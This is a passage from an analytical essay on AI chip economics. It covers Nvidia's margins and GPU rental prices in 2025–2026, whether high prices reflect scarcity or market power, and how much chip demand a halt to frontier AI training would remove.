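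The analysis above uses Nvidia's company-wide margin as the margin on a data-centre GPU, which it was not in 2016, when Nvidia earned most of its revenue from gaming cards. In fiscal 2026, data-centre products brought in $193.7 billion of its $215.9 billion in revenue, and gaming $16.0 billion. This shift could have raised Nvidia's average margin even if the margin on every product had stayed the same.

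Suppose Nvidia's data-centre products always had a margin of 80% and its other products always had a margin of 50%. If the data-centre share of revenue grew from 20% to 90%, the company's overall margin would rise from 56% to 77%, which is about what Nvidia reported. But data-centre buyers would have paid the same markup throughout, so rising margins would have hidden none of the progress in FLOP per dollar. These numbers are invented, but Nvidia's accounts alone cannot rule out something like this.

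### Chips with a smaller markup

Google's TPUs don't carry Nvidia's margin, so they offer a way to estimate the markup without relying on Nvidia's accounts. But for years Google did not sell them, so they had no purchase price.

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) makes two estimates of the value of each TPU version to work out what Google spent on training.

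- The low estimate starts from the manufacturing cost of a server with Nvidia's H100s, scales it by the TPU's performance, adjusts for the date and removes the cost of the rest of the server. For the TPU v4 of 2021 this gives $2,203.
- The high estimate is the price of an Nvidia GPU with the same performance. For the v4 this is $12,119.

They took the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product. It is $5,176 for the v4 and between $5,000 and $5,500 for the three earlier versions.

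Google gets the same FLOP per dollar as Nvidia's customers on the high estimate of TPU costs, 2.3 times as much on the middle estimate, and 5.5 times as much on the low one. Cottier and colleagues consider their TPU costs accurate only to within a factor of four. Their main result, the growth in the cost of training frontier models, is 2.4 times a year with TPUs included and about 2.9 times without them.

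Epoch AI instead uses what Google pays its partners, which gives the TPU v6e a score of 5.9, against 1 for an H100 at $26,000. Cottier and colleagues put the manufacturing cost of an H100 at $5,346. At that price, the H100 would score 4.9. Nvidia's markup therefore accounts for most of the gap, and the v6e is also about two years newer.

Nvidia's newer chips would score even higher. The GB300 scores 2.3 at its selling price and would score about 12, twice as much as the v6e, with an assumed margin of 80% removed. Google's figure still includes its partners' profit, so the comparison somewhat favors Nvidia. Still, there is little sign that in-house chips are cheap because of better engineering. Google and its partner Broadcom have begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, and those prices should show how much of the saving Google is willing to pass on.

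AMD would be a better comparison, because it sells GPUs to outside customers as Nvidia does. Its hardware has caught up on the arithmetic that matters most for AI. In 2017 Nvidia's best GPU was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's on 16-bit numbers. In 2025, Del Sozzo and colleagues find, AMD's MI355X was 12% faster than Nvidia's B300, with slightly more memory and 27% higher power use. (On 32-bit numbers the B300 was about seven times as fast, and on 64-bit numbers the MI355X was 63 times as fast, so a ranking by FLOP per dollar would depend on the format here too.)

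AMD's prices are harder to establish. Epoch AI estimates them from reported deals and executives' remarks, and groups AMD's chips with those of Huawei and Cambricon and with most TPUs. At the end of 2025 the group scored 2.4, close to the GB300's 2.3, but it mixes chips sold at a profit with chips valued near cost, so AMD's own score could be higher or lower. The MI355X offers more peak 16-bit performance per dollar than the B300 at any price up to 12% above the B300's. If it cost one fifth less than the B300, it would offer 1.4 times as much. But Nvidia's software is more mature, and many buyers would get less out of an AMD chip than its peak speed suggests.

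### How much improvement the margin holds

These comparisons put the current markup on Nvidia's data-centre chips at around 80%, close to the 82% estimated for the B200. The amount of hidden progress also depends on the markup in 2016, and the evidence for that is poor.

The TPU estimates are little help in judging whether margins rose. For the four versions from 2015 to 2021, the gap between manufacturing cost and the price of an equivalent GPU implies margins of 73% to 82%, which would mean that data-centre GPUs were already very profitable in 2015. But Cottier and colleagues estimated those manufacturing costs by projecting the H100's cost back in time at the rate at which GPU price-performance improves. That assumes cost and price moved together, so the method would produce a fairly steady margin even if actual margins had changed.

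The table shows how the result changes with the assumed margin on the P100, if a GB300 now earns the B200's 82%.

| Margin on the P100 in 2016 | Hidden gain in FLOP per dollar | Yearly growth from P100 to GB300 with the margin removed |
|---|---|---|
| 56% (the company average) | 2.4 times | 65% |
| 65% | 1.9 times | 61% |
| 75% | 1.4 times | 55% |
| 82% (no change) | none | 49% |

The P100 probably had a higher margin than the company average, since Nvidia charged $5,699 for one version and sold it to businesses, not gamers. A margin of 65% to 75% seems a reasonable guess, and would put the hidden gain between 1.4 and 1.9 times. The 1.76 from the company's accounts falls inside that range, though partly by luck. Its starting margin is probably too low for a data-centre chip and its ending margin is also too low, which affects the result in opposite directions.

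Little of this gain seems to have built up since 2023. Estimates of chip-level margins fell slightly, from above 85% for the H100 to 82% for the B200. If both are right, the lower margin by itself raised FLOP per dollar by a factor of about 1.2, so some of the rapid recent growth came from a smaller markup rather than better engineering. However, the two estimates come from different analysts, and the effect could disappear if either is off by a few percentage points.

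The recent rise in memory makers' margins, which these calculations count as a higher unit cost, would add to the total.

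## Are prices high because chips are scarce or because Nvidia has little competition?

Nvidia's high margin keeps some of the improvement in its chips from reaching buyers as lower prices. Whether weaker demand would change that depends on why the margin is high. A margin caused by scarcity disappears when the shortage ends, but one caused by market power can survive because buyers may still lack a good substitute in a smaller market.

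The chip in the earlier example costs $10,000 to make and sells for $40,000. If Nvidia would still charge $32,000 when chips were plentiful but buyers had no good substitute, then $8,000 of the margin comes from scarcity and $22,000 from market power. Ending the shortage would therefore raise FLOP per dollar by only 25%. If Nvidia instead had strong rivals and only the shortage kept the price up, ending it would push the price towards $10,000, and FLOP per dollar could rise almost fourfold.

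Nobody can observe the $32,000, so the evidence is indirect. Rents are the best sign of scarcity, because many cloud companies rent out the same chip and none has much control over the rent. Nvidia's prices and margins are a better guide to its market power.

### The H100's rent since 2023

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, publishes two series of H100 rental prices. One gives the range of rents on one-year contracts, excluding the highest and lowest 25%. The other is the composite index, which combines contract rents with the prices cloud providers post publicly.

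| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Composite index, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $1.90–2.10 | $3.91 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.34 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $2.82 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |
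| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | – |

The midpoint of the contract range fell from about $3.05 in early 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, a drop of 44%. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, clouds had plenty of GPUs in those years and competed on price to keep them in use. Most observers expected rents to keep falling as clouds installed Blackwell chips, which do the same work at lower cost.

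Instead, people began using AI agents, image and video generators and freely downloadable models much more, all of which need inference. The contract rent reached $2.35 in March 2026, 38% above its low five months earlier. Many renters could not get chips at any price. When SemiAnalysis looked for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left.

H100 rents were still high in the autumn. An index of completed rentals was at $2.74 in mid-October, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $2.95 for 28 November. Both are close to the contract rents of 2023, even though Nvidia has since released two newer generations of chips.

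Other chips became more expensive to rent too. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that monthly rents at clouds other than the largest ones rose 4.4% in November for the A100, the generation before the H100, and 10.9% for the B200. By the end of the month, a B200 cost $9.52 an hour and a B300 $10.85. The H200 cost $6.88, 2.3 times as much as an H100, although it is essentially an H100 with more and faster memory. Renters seem to be paying a great deal for memory, which FLOP per dollar doesn't measure.

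The first signs of falling rents came in late November. SpaceX rents chips to Anthropic and Google, among others. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* cites a SemiAnalysis note that SpaceX had cut its rent for small Blackwell clusters from about $15 an hour to $10–12, roughly what its large customers pay. Anthropic had also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX was offering them at around $5 an hour, 23% below the market rate.

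In early December, SemiAnalysis reported that contract rents for the B300 and GB300 had dropped 10% in a month, the first monthly fall it had seen, though it still considered demand strong. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026), Elon Musk replied that rents were falling only for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower networks, and were still rising for large, well-connected ones. Musk runs SpaceX, which rents out chips and was looking for more to rent, so he knows the market but also has a stake in it.

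New supply seems to explain much of the turn. The US government has barred Chinese companies from using advanced chips in South-East Asian data centres, which frees chips for American customers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, also cites a JPMorgan estimate that AI chip shipments will grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027. Demand may also have been somewhat overstated. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cites brokers who said some AI start-ups had rented more servers than they could use.

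### Why the rental indices disagree

Each index measures a different part of the market.

| Measure | What goes into it | H100 reading in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis contract survey | Monthly answers from more than 100 clouds, buyers and sellers | $2.10–2.70 (April) |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Prices from many clouds combined with the survey, with the largest clouds weighing most | $2.80 (March) |
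| Completed rentals | Actual deals at specialist GPU clouds, with larger volumes weighing more | $2.74 (16 October) |
| Advertised rates | The median of 36 listings from 34 providers | $3.53 (12–18 October) |

The last two readings come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). They cover almost the same days, but the advertised rate is 29% higher than the transaction rate. Advertised rates are for customers who rent on demand, with no commitment, while large customers negotiate privately.

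Posted prices also react late. A cloud that rents chips on demand usually keeps the same price for months while the share of its chips in use rises and falls. It changes the price only when too many chips are idle or none are free. The cloud company Nebius, for example, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia GPUs by 17–21% in a single step on 1 October 2026 (Scott, 2026).

That delay helps explain why the composite index fell by about 1% between October 2025 and March 2026 while contract rents rose 38%. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April, so few customers could get the posted price. After a halt, the same delay would mean that chips sat idle and contracts got cheaper before posted prices fell.

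Indices can even differ on whether rents are rising or falling. Parekh cites the data firm Ornn's index of actual deals, in which the B200's rent had fallen about 9% since early November, while EconoTimes reports a 10.9% rise for the month. Both could be right if rents peaked early in November, because the month's average could still be higher than October's. It would take several months of falling contract rents to show that the shortage was over.

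### How large the shortage is, and which inputs are short

Nvidia says supply is limiting its sales. On the August call, Kress forecast revenue growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028 and called it "a supply-constrained outlook". Meeting customers' own forecasts would have doubled revenue, so Nvidia expected to supply about 85% of demand (1.7 / 2.0) at its planned prices. It did not expect to close the gap before the end of that fiscal year, in January 2028.

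Nvidia has since become more optimistic about supply, but EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026) reports that on 1 December Kress still saw more demand than the company could meet.

Based on the August figures, demand would have to come in 15% below customers' forecasts to end the shortage. The true gap may be smaller, because buyers who expect to receive less than they ask for have a reason to ask for more than they need. The start-ups that are now renting out spare servers may have done this.

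Several inputs are scarce at once. Manufacturing Dive lists high-speed memory, silicon and data centres still under construction. SemiAnalysis names TSMC's N3 process, one of the company's most advanced, along with HBM, ordinary memory and flash storage. In early 2026 it expected contract prices for two common kinds of ordinary memory to reach four to five times their level a year earlier. Huang said that sites with land, power and a finished building often take two or three years to secure.

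Nvidia earns only the part of the scarcity profit that its suppliers and customers don't take, and the split depends on which input is scarcest. If memory is the limit, memory makers can raise their prices until they take much of what buyers would pay for an extra chip, and their recent margins suggest they have done so. If powered buildings are the limit, the profit goes to their owners, because a chip is of little use to a buyer who has nowhere to install it.

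Server makers have taken some of it too. SemiAnalysis reports that in January 2026 they raised AI server prices by much more than the cost of components had risen. Some clouds then delayed or dropped plans to install new chips, which made rental capacity even scarcer.

### Nvidia's margin when rents were low

Rental prices in October 2025 are a partial test of how much Nvidia's margin depends on scarcity. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour and owning one in a data centre cost $1.57, so cloud providers were earning little more than a normal return. If Nvidia's margin came mainly from a shortage of computing, it should have been low then too.

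NVIDIA (2025) reported a gross margin of 73.4% for the quarter that ended that month. A year later, when H100 rents were far higher, the margin was 74.8%, only 1.4 percentage points more.

The test has two flaws. First, the 73.4% margin already included some profit from scarcity. By late 2025 Nvidia was selling mostly Blackwell chips, which were scarce even though the older H100 was cheap, and Huang said that cloud GPUs were sold out. Second, memory became much more expensive over the following year, and the margin might have risen further if it hadn't. Still, the margin hardly moved while rents for an older chip rose by more than half, and that looks more like the result of market power than of scarcity.

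### What ties buyers to Nvidia

Software is the oldest tie between Nvidia and its customers. Developers program Nvidia's GPUs with CUDA, a set of tools that works only on Nvidia's hardware, and have built much of the world's AI software on it. A company that switches to another chip has to rewrite or retune some of its code, and a new model may run badly on that chip at first.

Networking is the second thing that ties buyers to Nvidia. Large models run on many chips at once, and the chips spend much of their time exchanging data. Nvidia's NVLink connects 72 GPUs in a rack so closely that they can work almost like a single processor. Nvidia also sells the networks that connect racks to each other, the conventional processors and the finished systems, so a buyer who wants to replace the GPUs may have to replace much of the other equipment too.

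Huang argues that most companies have neither the skill nor the wish to assemble such a system from several vendors. About half of Nvidia's data-centre business comes from customers other than the largest cloud providers, such as governments, ordinary companies and specialist cloud providers, and he says these customers don't buy custom chips. He has a strong incentive to tell investors this, but it is plausible, because designing a chip pays off only for a firm that will use it in huge numbers.

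Financing has become a third way that Nvidia ties customers to its chips. By August 2026 Nvidia had invested almost $50 billion in frontier AI companies. It had also arranged partnerships with investment firms to raise more than $500 billion for their data centres, and offered one developer credit support for nearly two gigawatts of computing. A campus in Portsmouth that is to supply OpenAI with 4.25 gigawatts will host only Nvidia's chips.

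Scarcity and market power also reinforce each other. Nvidia's commitments to buy from suppliers grew from $119 billion in the spring to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Google, Amazon and AMD also need HBM and advanced packaging, and cannot use capacity that suppliers have already promised to Nvidia. Some buyers may lack a substitute only because rivals cannot make enough chips. If the shortage ended, part of the margin that seems to come from market power could therefore disappear later, as rivals expanded.

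### Nvidia's prices as rivals improved

Buyers have more alternatives than they did two years ago. AMD has caught up with Nvidia on peak 16-bit speed, and Amazon has its Trainium chips. Google Cloud recorded its first revenue from selling TPU systems in the quarter to June 2026. EconoTimes reports that the investment bank Evercore ISI expects Google to sell $75 billion of TPUs to outside customers in 2027 and $113 billion in 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic are designing their own chips.

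So far rivals have had little visible effect on Nvidia's prices, which are due to rise in early 2027. Amazon has its own Trainium chips but is still adding two million Nvidia GPUs by the middle of 2028. Evercore's forecast for Google's chip sales in 2027 equals less than two months of Nvidia's revenue at the rate Nvidia expects for the current quarter.

These facts do not show how Nvidia would respond to rivals in a weak market. During a shortage, every maker of good AI chips can sell all it produces, so none gains much by undercutting the others. If AMD or Google had idle capacity, they could win customers by cutting prices, and Nvidia would have to match them or lose sales.

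Nvidia may already be competing without lowering its official prices. It can make its chips easier to afford by investing in a customer, guaranteeing a loan or promising to rent unused capacity. Nvidia receives shares or part of the revenue in return, so these are not simple discounts. But they would allow the effective price to fall without changing the price-performance data.

Nvidia sold some H200s in China under US licences in the quarter to July. These sales came to less than 1% of data-centre revenue, and Kress said that they reduced the company's average margin. Competition may be part of the reason, because Chinese buyers can choose domestic chips, but the age of the H200 and the terms of the licences could also explain the lower margin.

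### Does Nvidia charge less than it could?

A seller that turns customers away could usually charge more. If Nvidia can meet 85% of demand and each 1% increase in price reduces orders by 1%, a price about 18% higher would balance supply and demand. If each 1% increase reduces orders by only 0.5%, the price could rise by about 38%. SemiAnalysis believes that demand currently responds little to price, because AI tools are worth far more to many users than they cost.

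Rents support the same conclusion. SemiAnalysis equates 100 megawatts of data-centre power with about 48,000 GB300 GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that building a data centre and filling it with hardware costs $44 billion per gigawatt, which works out to about $92,000 per GPU. A B300 rented out all year at $10.85 an hour would bring in $95,000. Huang said in August that he had heard of customers recovering their investment in less than a year, which is possible at this rent if running costs are excluded.

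But few chips earn that much. AI developers rent very many of them on four- or five-year contracts, which SemiAnalysis finds usually earn a cloud provider a return of 10% to 20% a year. That is good but not extraordinary. The exceptional profits go to providers with chips available for shorter rentals when rents are high. Nvidia therefore leaves its customers some of the profit from scarcity, but less than the highest rents suggest.

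Nvidia may have good reasons to hold prices down. Customers order long in advance, and sudden price rises would push them towards other chips. Specialist clouds also matter to Nvidia because, unlike Google and Amazon, they don't design rivals to its GPUs, and they can borrow and buy more when they are profitable.

If Nvidia does charge less than the market would bear, a fall in demand would first shorten the queue of buyers and reduce rents. Nvidia would not need to cut its prices until the queue was gone. Events in late 2026 fit this order. The B300's rent had fallen 24% from its October peak on Ornn's index, while Nvidia had kept its sales forecast and announced no price cuts. But some of its hardware was becoming harder to sell, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*.

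### Falling chip shares

Shares in chip companies had fallen sharply before rents started to decline. On 20 November the Nasdaq Composite was 18% below its October record and Nvidia was worth about $2.7 trillion less than at its peak. *AI Stock Crash* (Petrov, 2026) notes that GPU and memory prices kept rising through November, except for wholesale flash memory prices, which fell.

Chip rents and share prices can move in different directions because rent is the price of using a chip now, while a share price depends on the profits investors expect over many years. If investors believed that the shortage would end in 2028, shares could fall at once while rents stayed high. SemiAnalysis forecasts that spending on AI chips will fall 28% in 2028, to $758 billion.

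Some of the decline in shares had nothing to do with demand for AI chips. Tom's Hardware's *Intel’s woes wipe out $1 trillion of semiconductor market cap* attributes one day's losses to Intel and the PC market. The decline is therefore weak evidence that scarcity was ending, and it doesn't show whether Nvidia's margin would survive the end of a shortage.

### A rough split

The size of the scarcity margin depends on what Nvidia would charge without a shortage. The table compares the current company-wide margin of 74.8% with three lower margins, keeping unit cost constant. The first is Nvidia's margin in October 2025, the third is its margin at the end of fiscal 2017, before the AI boom, and the second is a value between them.

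| Nvidia's margin without a shortage | Share of today's gross profit that comes from scarcity | Gain in FLOP per dollar when the shortage ends |
|---|---|---|
| 73.4% | 7% | 1.06 times |
| 65% | 37% | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 49% | 1.6 times |

The first row probably understates the effect of scarcity, since Blackwell chips were already hard to get in October 2025. The last row probably overstates it, because Nvidia sold mostly gaming cards at that time, probably at lower margins. An estimate of 65% to 73% for Nvidia's margin without a shortage seems reasonable, and would mean that most of its profit comes from market power.

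Renters could gain more than buyers if the chip shortage ended. If the H100's rent fell from $2.95 back to its 2025 low of $1.70, FLOP per rental dollar would rise by a factor of 1.7, even if Nvidia did not cut its prices.

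## How much demand for chips would a training halt remove?

Since Nvidia expected in August to meet only about 85% of demand, a training halt would have to remove more than about 15% of it before the company sold fewer chips. Whether a halt would remove that much depends on what it forbids and how fast other uses of AI chips keep growing.

### Four cases

The mildest halt is a cap on the size of training runs. Developers could still experiment and train smaller models, so the cap would remove demand only for the very large, tightly connected clusters that a record-breaking run needs.

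A broader halt would end all frontier training and the experiments that support it. Developers would need no new chips for research and could use their existing research chips for inference. They would still buy chips to serve users, and companies that don't build frontier models would buy as before.

A stricter rule might also limit inference or the sale of chips. Limiting inference would lower demand for chips and push their prices down. Limiting sales would leave demand unchanged but keep buyers from getting new chips, so existing chips would become scarcer and rental prices would probably rise.

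In the last case, the market crashes without a training halt. Developers may still train whatever they can pay for, but investors stop financing data centres. Buyers first stop purchasing capacity for future growth, whether they meant it for training or inference.

### How AI companies divide their computing

AI companies usually count training and experiments together as research and development (R&D). In 2024 OpenAI spent $3 billion on training, $1.8 billion on inference and $1 billion on research computing spread over several years, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected. R&D therefore made up about 70% of the total. For 2025, Epoch AI cites a projection of about $9 billion for R&D, and media reports put OpenAI's total cloud bill at $16 billion, so the R&D share would have fallen to 56%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) also shows R&D and inference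 taking roughly equal shares in 2025.

Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on computing for R&D in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference, so R&D took 60% of the total. The prospectus for Anthropic's share offering suggests that R&D's share has since grown. Computing and infrastructure cost the company $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, estimates that most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

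Epoch AI finds that OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, use only a small part of their R&D computing for final training runs, which produce the models they release. Frontier companies have many plausible research directions to test, so they spend heavily on experiments. A cap on the largest runs would not affect most of that spending.

### Training as a share of all AI computing

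Epoch AI estimates how much computing five leading developers used in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents (the number of H100s with the same peak speed). The table shows each estimate multiplied by the share that goes to R&D. The shares for OpenAI and Anthropic come from the figures above, and the 50% for the other three is an assumption.

| Developer | Computing used (millions of H100 equivalents) | R&D share | R&D computing (millions) |
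|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 50% | 0.87 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 50% (assumed) | 0.79 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 60% | 0.71 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 50% (assumed) | 0.50 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 50% (assumed) | 0.31 |
| Total | 6.13 | 52% | 3.18 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's working AI chips were equivalent to about 16 million H100s at that date. The five developers therefore used 38% of the total, and their R&D used 20%. If final training runs take 10–20% of R&D computing, which is a guess at what "small" means, they account for 2–4% of the world total.

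The 20% estimate is uncertain, and other plausible assumptions give 16% to 32%. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but nobody knows exactly how many were running. If all of them were, R&D used 16%. If installation takes six months, only 12 million were running and R&D used 27%. That share rises to 32% if, in addition, the three developers with assumed shares put 70% of their computing into R&D.

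Most AI chips are used for work other than frontier training. Google says about half of its machine learning computing goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as business users of Google's own models. According to outside estimates, Meta was using about half of its chips in mid-2025 for recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see. Smaller developers, freely downloadable models and image generators also use many chips. Some of this work is training, but a halt to frontier training would not cover it.

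The share of chip demand that a training halt would remove is growing. OpenAI and Anthropic have been quadrupling their computing power each year, while the world total has been tripling. If both trends continued, the two companies would double their share of the world's computing power in two and a half years, and a halt in 2028 would remove more demand than one now.

### From computing in use to new orders

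Chip sales depend much more on how fast computing capacity is growing than on how much is already in use. Epoch AI estimates that installed capacity tripled in 2025 and expects similar growth in 2026. At that rate, buyers add about 200 units of computing during the year for every 100 in place at the start.

Suppose a halt ends all frontier R&D and frees 20 of the 100 units. If every other use still triples, from 80 units to 240, owners need 140 new units instead of 200, and orders fall by 30%. The fall is larger than R&D's 20% share because it has two parts. R&D no longer needs 40 new units, and the 20 freed ones replace purchases that other users would have made. With r for the share that stops and G for the yearly growth factor of all uses, orders fall by

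r × G / (G − 1).

The next table shows the four cases under the same reasoning, but with slower growth in the remaining uses. Final training runs count as 3 units. In the third case, the rule also freezes the five developers' inference, about 18 units, at its level on the day of the halt.

| Case | Fall in orders if remaining uses triple | If they double | If they grow 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on the largest runs | 5% | 53% | 77% |
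| Halt to all frontier R&D | 30% | 70% | 90% |
| Halt to R&D, with frontier inference frozen | 48% | 79% | 95% |
| Market crash with no halt | none | 50% | 75% |

These are falls in the first year. They leave out replacements for worn-out chips, which would make the falls smaller. They also leave out a limit on chip sales, under which the rule would set the size of the fall.

Growth in other uses affects chip demand more than training's share does. A crash that slowed growth from 200% to 50% would remove 75% of orders, even with no legal limits on training. A complete halt to frontier R&D would remove 30% of orders if nobody else changed their plans.

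Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, so its sales would fall by less than demand. If demand dropped from 100 to 70 and Nvidia could supply only 85, its sales would fall from 85 to 70, or 18%. A cap on the largest training runs would leave demand at about 95, which is still above supply, so Nvidia would sell as many chips as before.

Spending figures provide a rough check on the R&D share. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, up from about $16 billion. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. If it spends the same in the fourth, its bill for 2026 will be about $29 billion, up from $6.8 billion. If half of OpenAI's increase and two thirds of Anthropic's go to R&D, the two companies together have added about $32 billion a year to their spending on R&D computing.

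In Epoch's model, a data centre that costs $44 billion to build costs $8.5 billion a year to own and run. At that ratio, $32 billion a year pays for about $160 billion of new data centres. That is 16% of the industry's investment, which is approaching $1 trillion a year. The estimates of computing in use imply 15% for the same two companies in 2026. The inputs are too rough to expect such close agreement, but it makes a large error in the R&D share less likely.

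### Would inference absorb the freed chips?

If inference and other uses grew from 80 units to 100, they would need all the chips that a full halt had freed. That growth would take about two and a half months if use tripled each year, four months if it doubled, and between six and seven months if it grew by 50%.

Much of the demand for computing capacity went unmet in 2026. *Racing to Sustain Jevons' Paradox* (Tunguz, 2026) quotes the heads of Alphabet and Amazon saying on their summer earnings calls that Alphabet was still short of supply and that Amazon expected to lack capacity through 2027. To get more, Anthropic spent $5 billion of its $9.9 billion third-quarter computing bill on short-term capacity, which cost much more than the same capacity under a multi-year contract, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026).

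Estimates of the shortage vary widely. Axios' *Tech stock slump could be a reality-check moment* quotes a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who thought in June that demand was at least five times supply, while Nvidia's figures imply about 1.2 times. Nvidia's number is the better guide because it reflects what customers planned to order at actual prices. A fivefold shortage would also have pushed rents up much further than they went.

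Users also respond to price. AI companies charge for usage by the token, which is a fragment of a word. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports data from the payments company Ramp on what American businesses pay. The average price of a million tokens fell 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68. The top 1% of spenders cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

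These numbers give a rough estimate of the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use grows when the price falls by one percent. Between the start of August and early September, the average price fell 38% at OpenAI and 22% at Anthropic. If the largest customers paid 22–38% less per token and spent 10% less, they used 15–45% more tokens, which implies an elasticity of 0.6 to 0.8. Part of the fall in price came from customers switching to smaller models, which need fewer chips per token, so chip use grew less than token use. The long-run elasticity is probably higher, because a month is too short for companies to find new uses for cheaper AI.

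Other uses would have to grow by 25% to take up the freed chips at once. With an elasticity of e, the price would have to fall to

1.25^(−1/e)

of its old level. That is a cut of 27% if e is 0.7, and 11% if e is 2.

AI companies could afford such price cuts. Anthropic earned $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent less than $3 billion on computing to serve its customers. But with an elasticity below one, cutting prices reduces a company's revenue, so a company would do it only under pressure from competitors. OpenAI has created some of that pressure by cutting the price of one of its smaller models by 80%. Without such pressure, a company with idle training chips might prefer to let its leases lapse, and other renters would then get the chips for less.

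Rents in the autumn suggest that demand responds more strongly to price. Parekh cites a 48% rise in the rent for a B200 and a 49% fall in Anthropic's token prices between late August and the end of November as possible evidence of Jevons' paradox, in which demand for a resource grows when it becomes cheaper to use. EconoTimes reported that paid use of AI models rose 79% as average prices fell in November. But new models also came out during those months, and developers were renting more chips for training, so cheaper tokens explain only part of the rise in rents.

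Spending per user shows signs of levelling off. Ramp's largest spenders now pay about $7,200 per employee each month. Frontier models' share of usage fell from 53% in early August to 45% in September, as companies steered employees towards cheaper models. Uber reportedly used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months and now limits what each employee may spend.

Total spending was still growing quickly. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose to $17 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the 45% increase in three months disappointing, though at that rate revenue would more than quadruple in a year. Even much slower growth would put the freed chips to use within a year, but it would not keep orders for new chips at their old level.

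### Orders for models that a halt would prevent

Developers reserve computing years ahead, and many of these reservations make sense only if models get much better. Anthropic had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About half, $451.6 billion, falls due by the end of 2030, an average of more than $100 billion a year. The company's revenue was running at $81 billion a year at the end of October 2026.

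Some of this capacity falls under contracts worth $125–150 billion that start between 2028 and 2031, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Anthropic would need far more customers, or customers who pay far more, to pay for them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. A halt to frontier R&D would forbid Anthropic from carrying out that plan.

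Token prices show that income depends on new releases. In Ramp's data, the average price that Anthropic and OpenAI received jumped when each launched a new flagship model and then drifted back down. During a halt, no launches would lift prices again. Existing models would still compete, so revenue per chip would probably fall even if people used the models more.

Lower expectations of growth could easily reduce orders by more than the direct loss of training demand. If chip buyers had expected all uses to triple and now expected them to double, orders after a full halt would fall by 70% instead of 30%. Expectations might fall less if everyone believed the halt would be short. Developers would then want to keep their reservations, since a company that gave up its place in the queue would start behind its rivals when training resumed.

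### Data centres that nobody can unbuild

People who discuss AI risk online have argued that a slowdown would make computing cheap. A developer can stop training at short notice, but owners can't undo their investment in the data centres being built for inference, which cost far more in total and need years of use to pay for themselves. If training stopped, the chips would stay on the market and supply would exceed the remaining demand. Cloud companies would take most of the loss. AI companies might come out about even, since they would lose funding from investors but pay less for computing.

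The numbers above support the claim about relative size, since frontier R&D uses about a fifth of AI computing. The claim that developers can cut their spending quickly is only partly right. Anthropic could stop using chips for research tomorrow, but many of its contracts run for years, and it would still owe the rent. It might then bear much of the loss that, according to the argument, would fall on cloud companies.

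Other contracts are easy to end. Short-term capacity made up half of Anthropic's bill in the third quarter. Parekh reports that either side can end SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google on 90 days' notice. Forlini puts Anthropic's deals with SpaceX at up to $120.5 billion through 2029. Chips rented under such contracts could return to the rental market within a few months of a halt, while factories were still delivering new ones.

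Sunk investment can also support demand for new chips. An owner who has finished a building and connected it to the grid can't recover what they spent by leaving it empty, so it is worth filling if future rents would cover the chips, servers and electricity. About a third of a data centre's cost goes on things other than computing hardware, so rents too low to justify building a new data centre could still justify filling an existing one. Chip orders would then fall more slowly than plans for new sites.

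Researchers who were still free to work would also get cheap computing for as long as the chips lasted, perhaps three years or more. Worryingly, they might use it to find more efficient ways of building AI, which a halt on only the largest runs would allow.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

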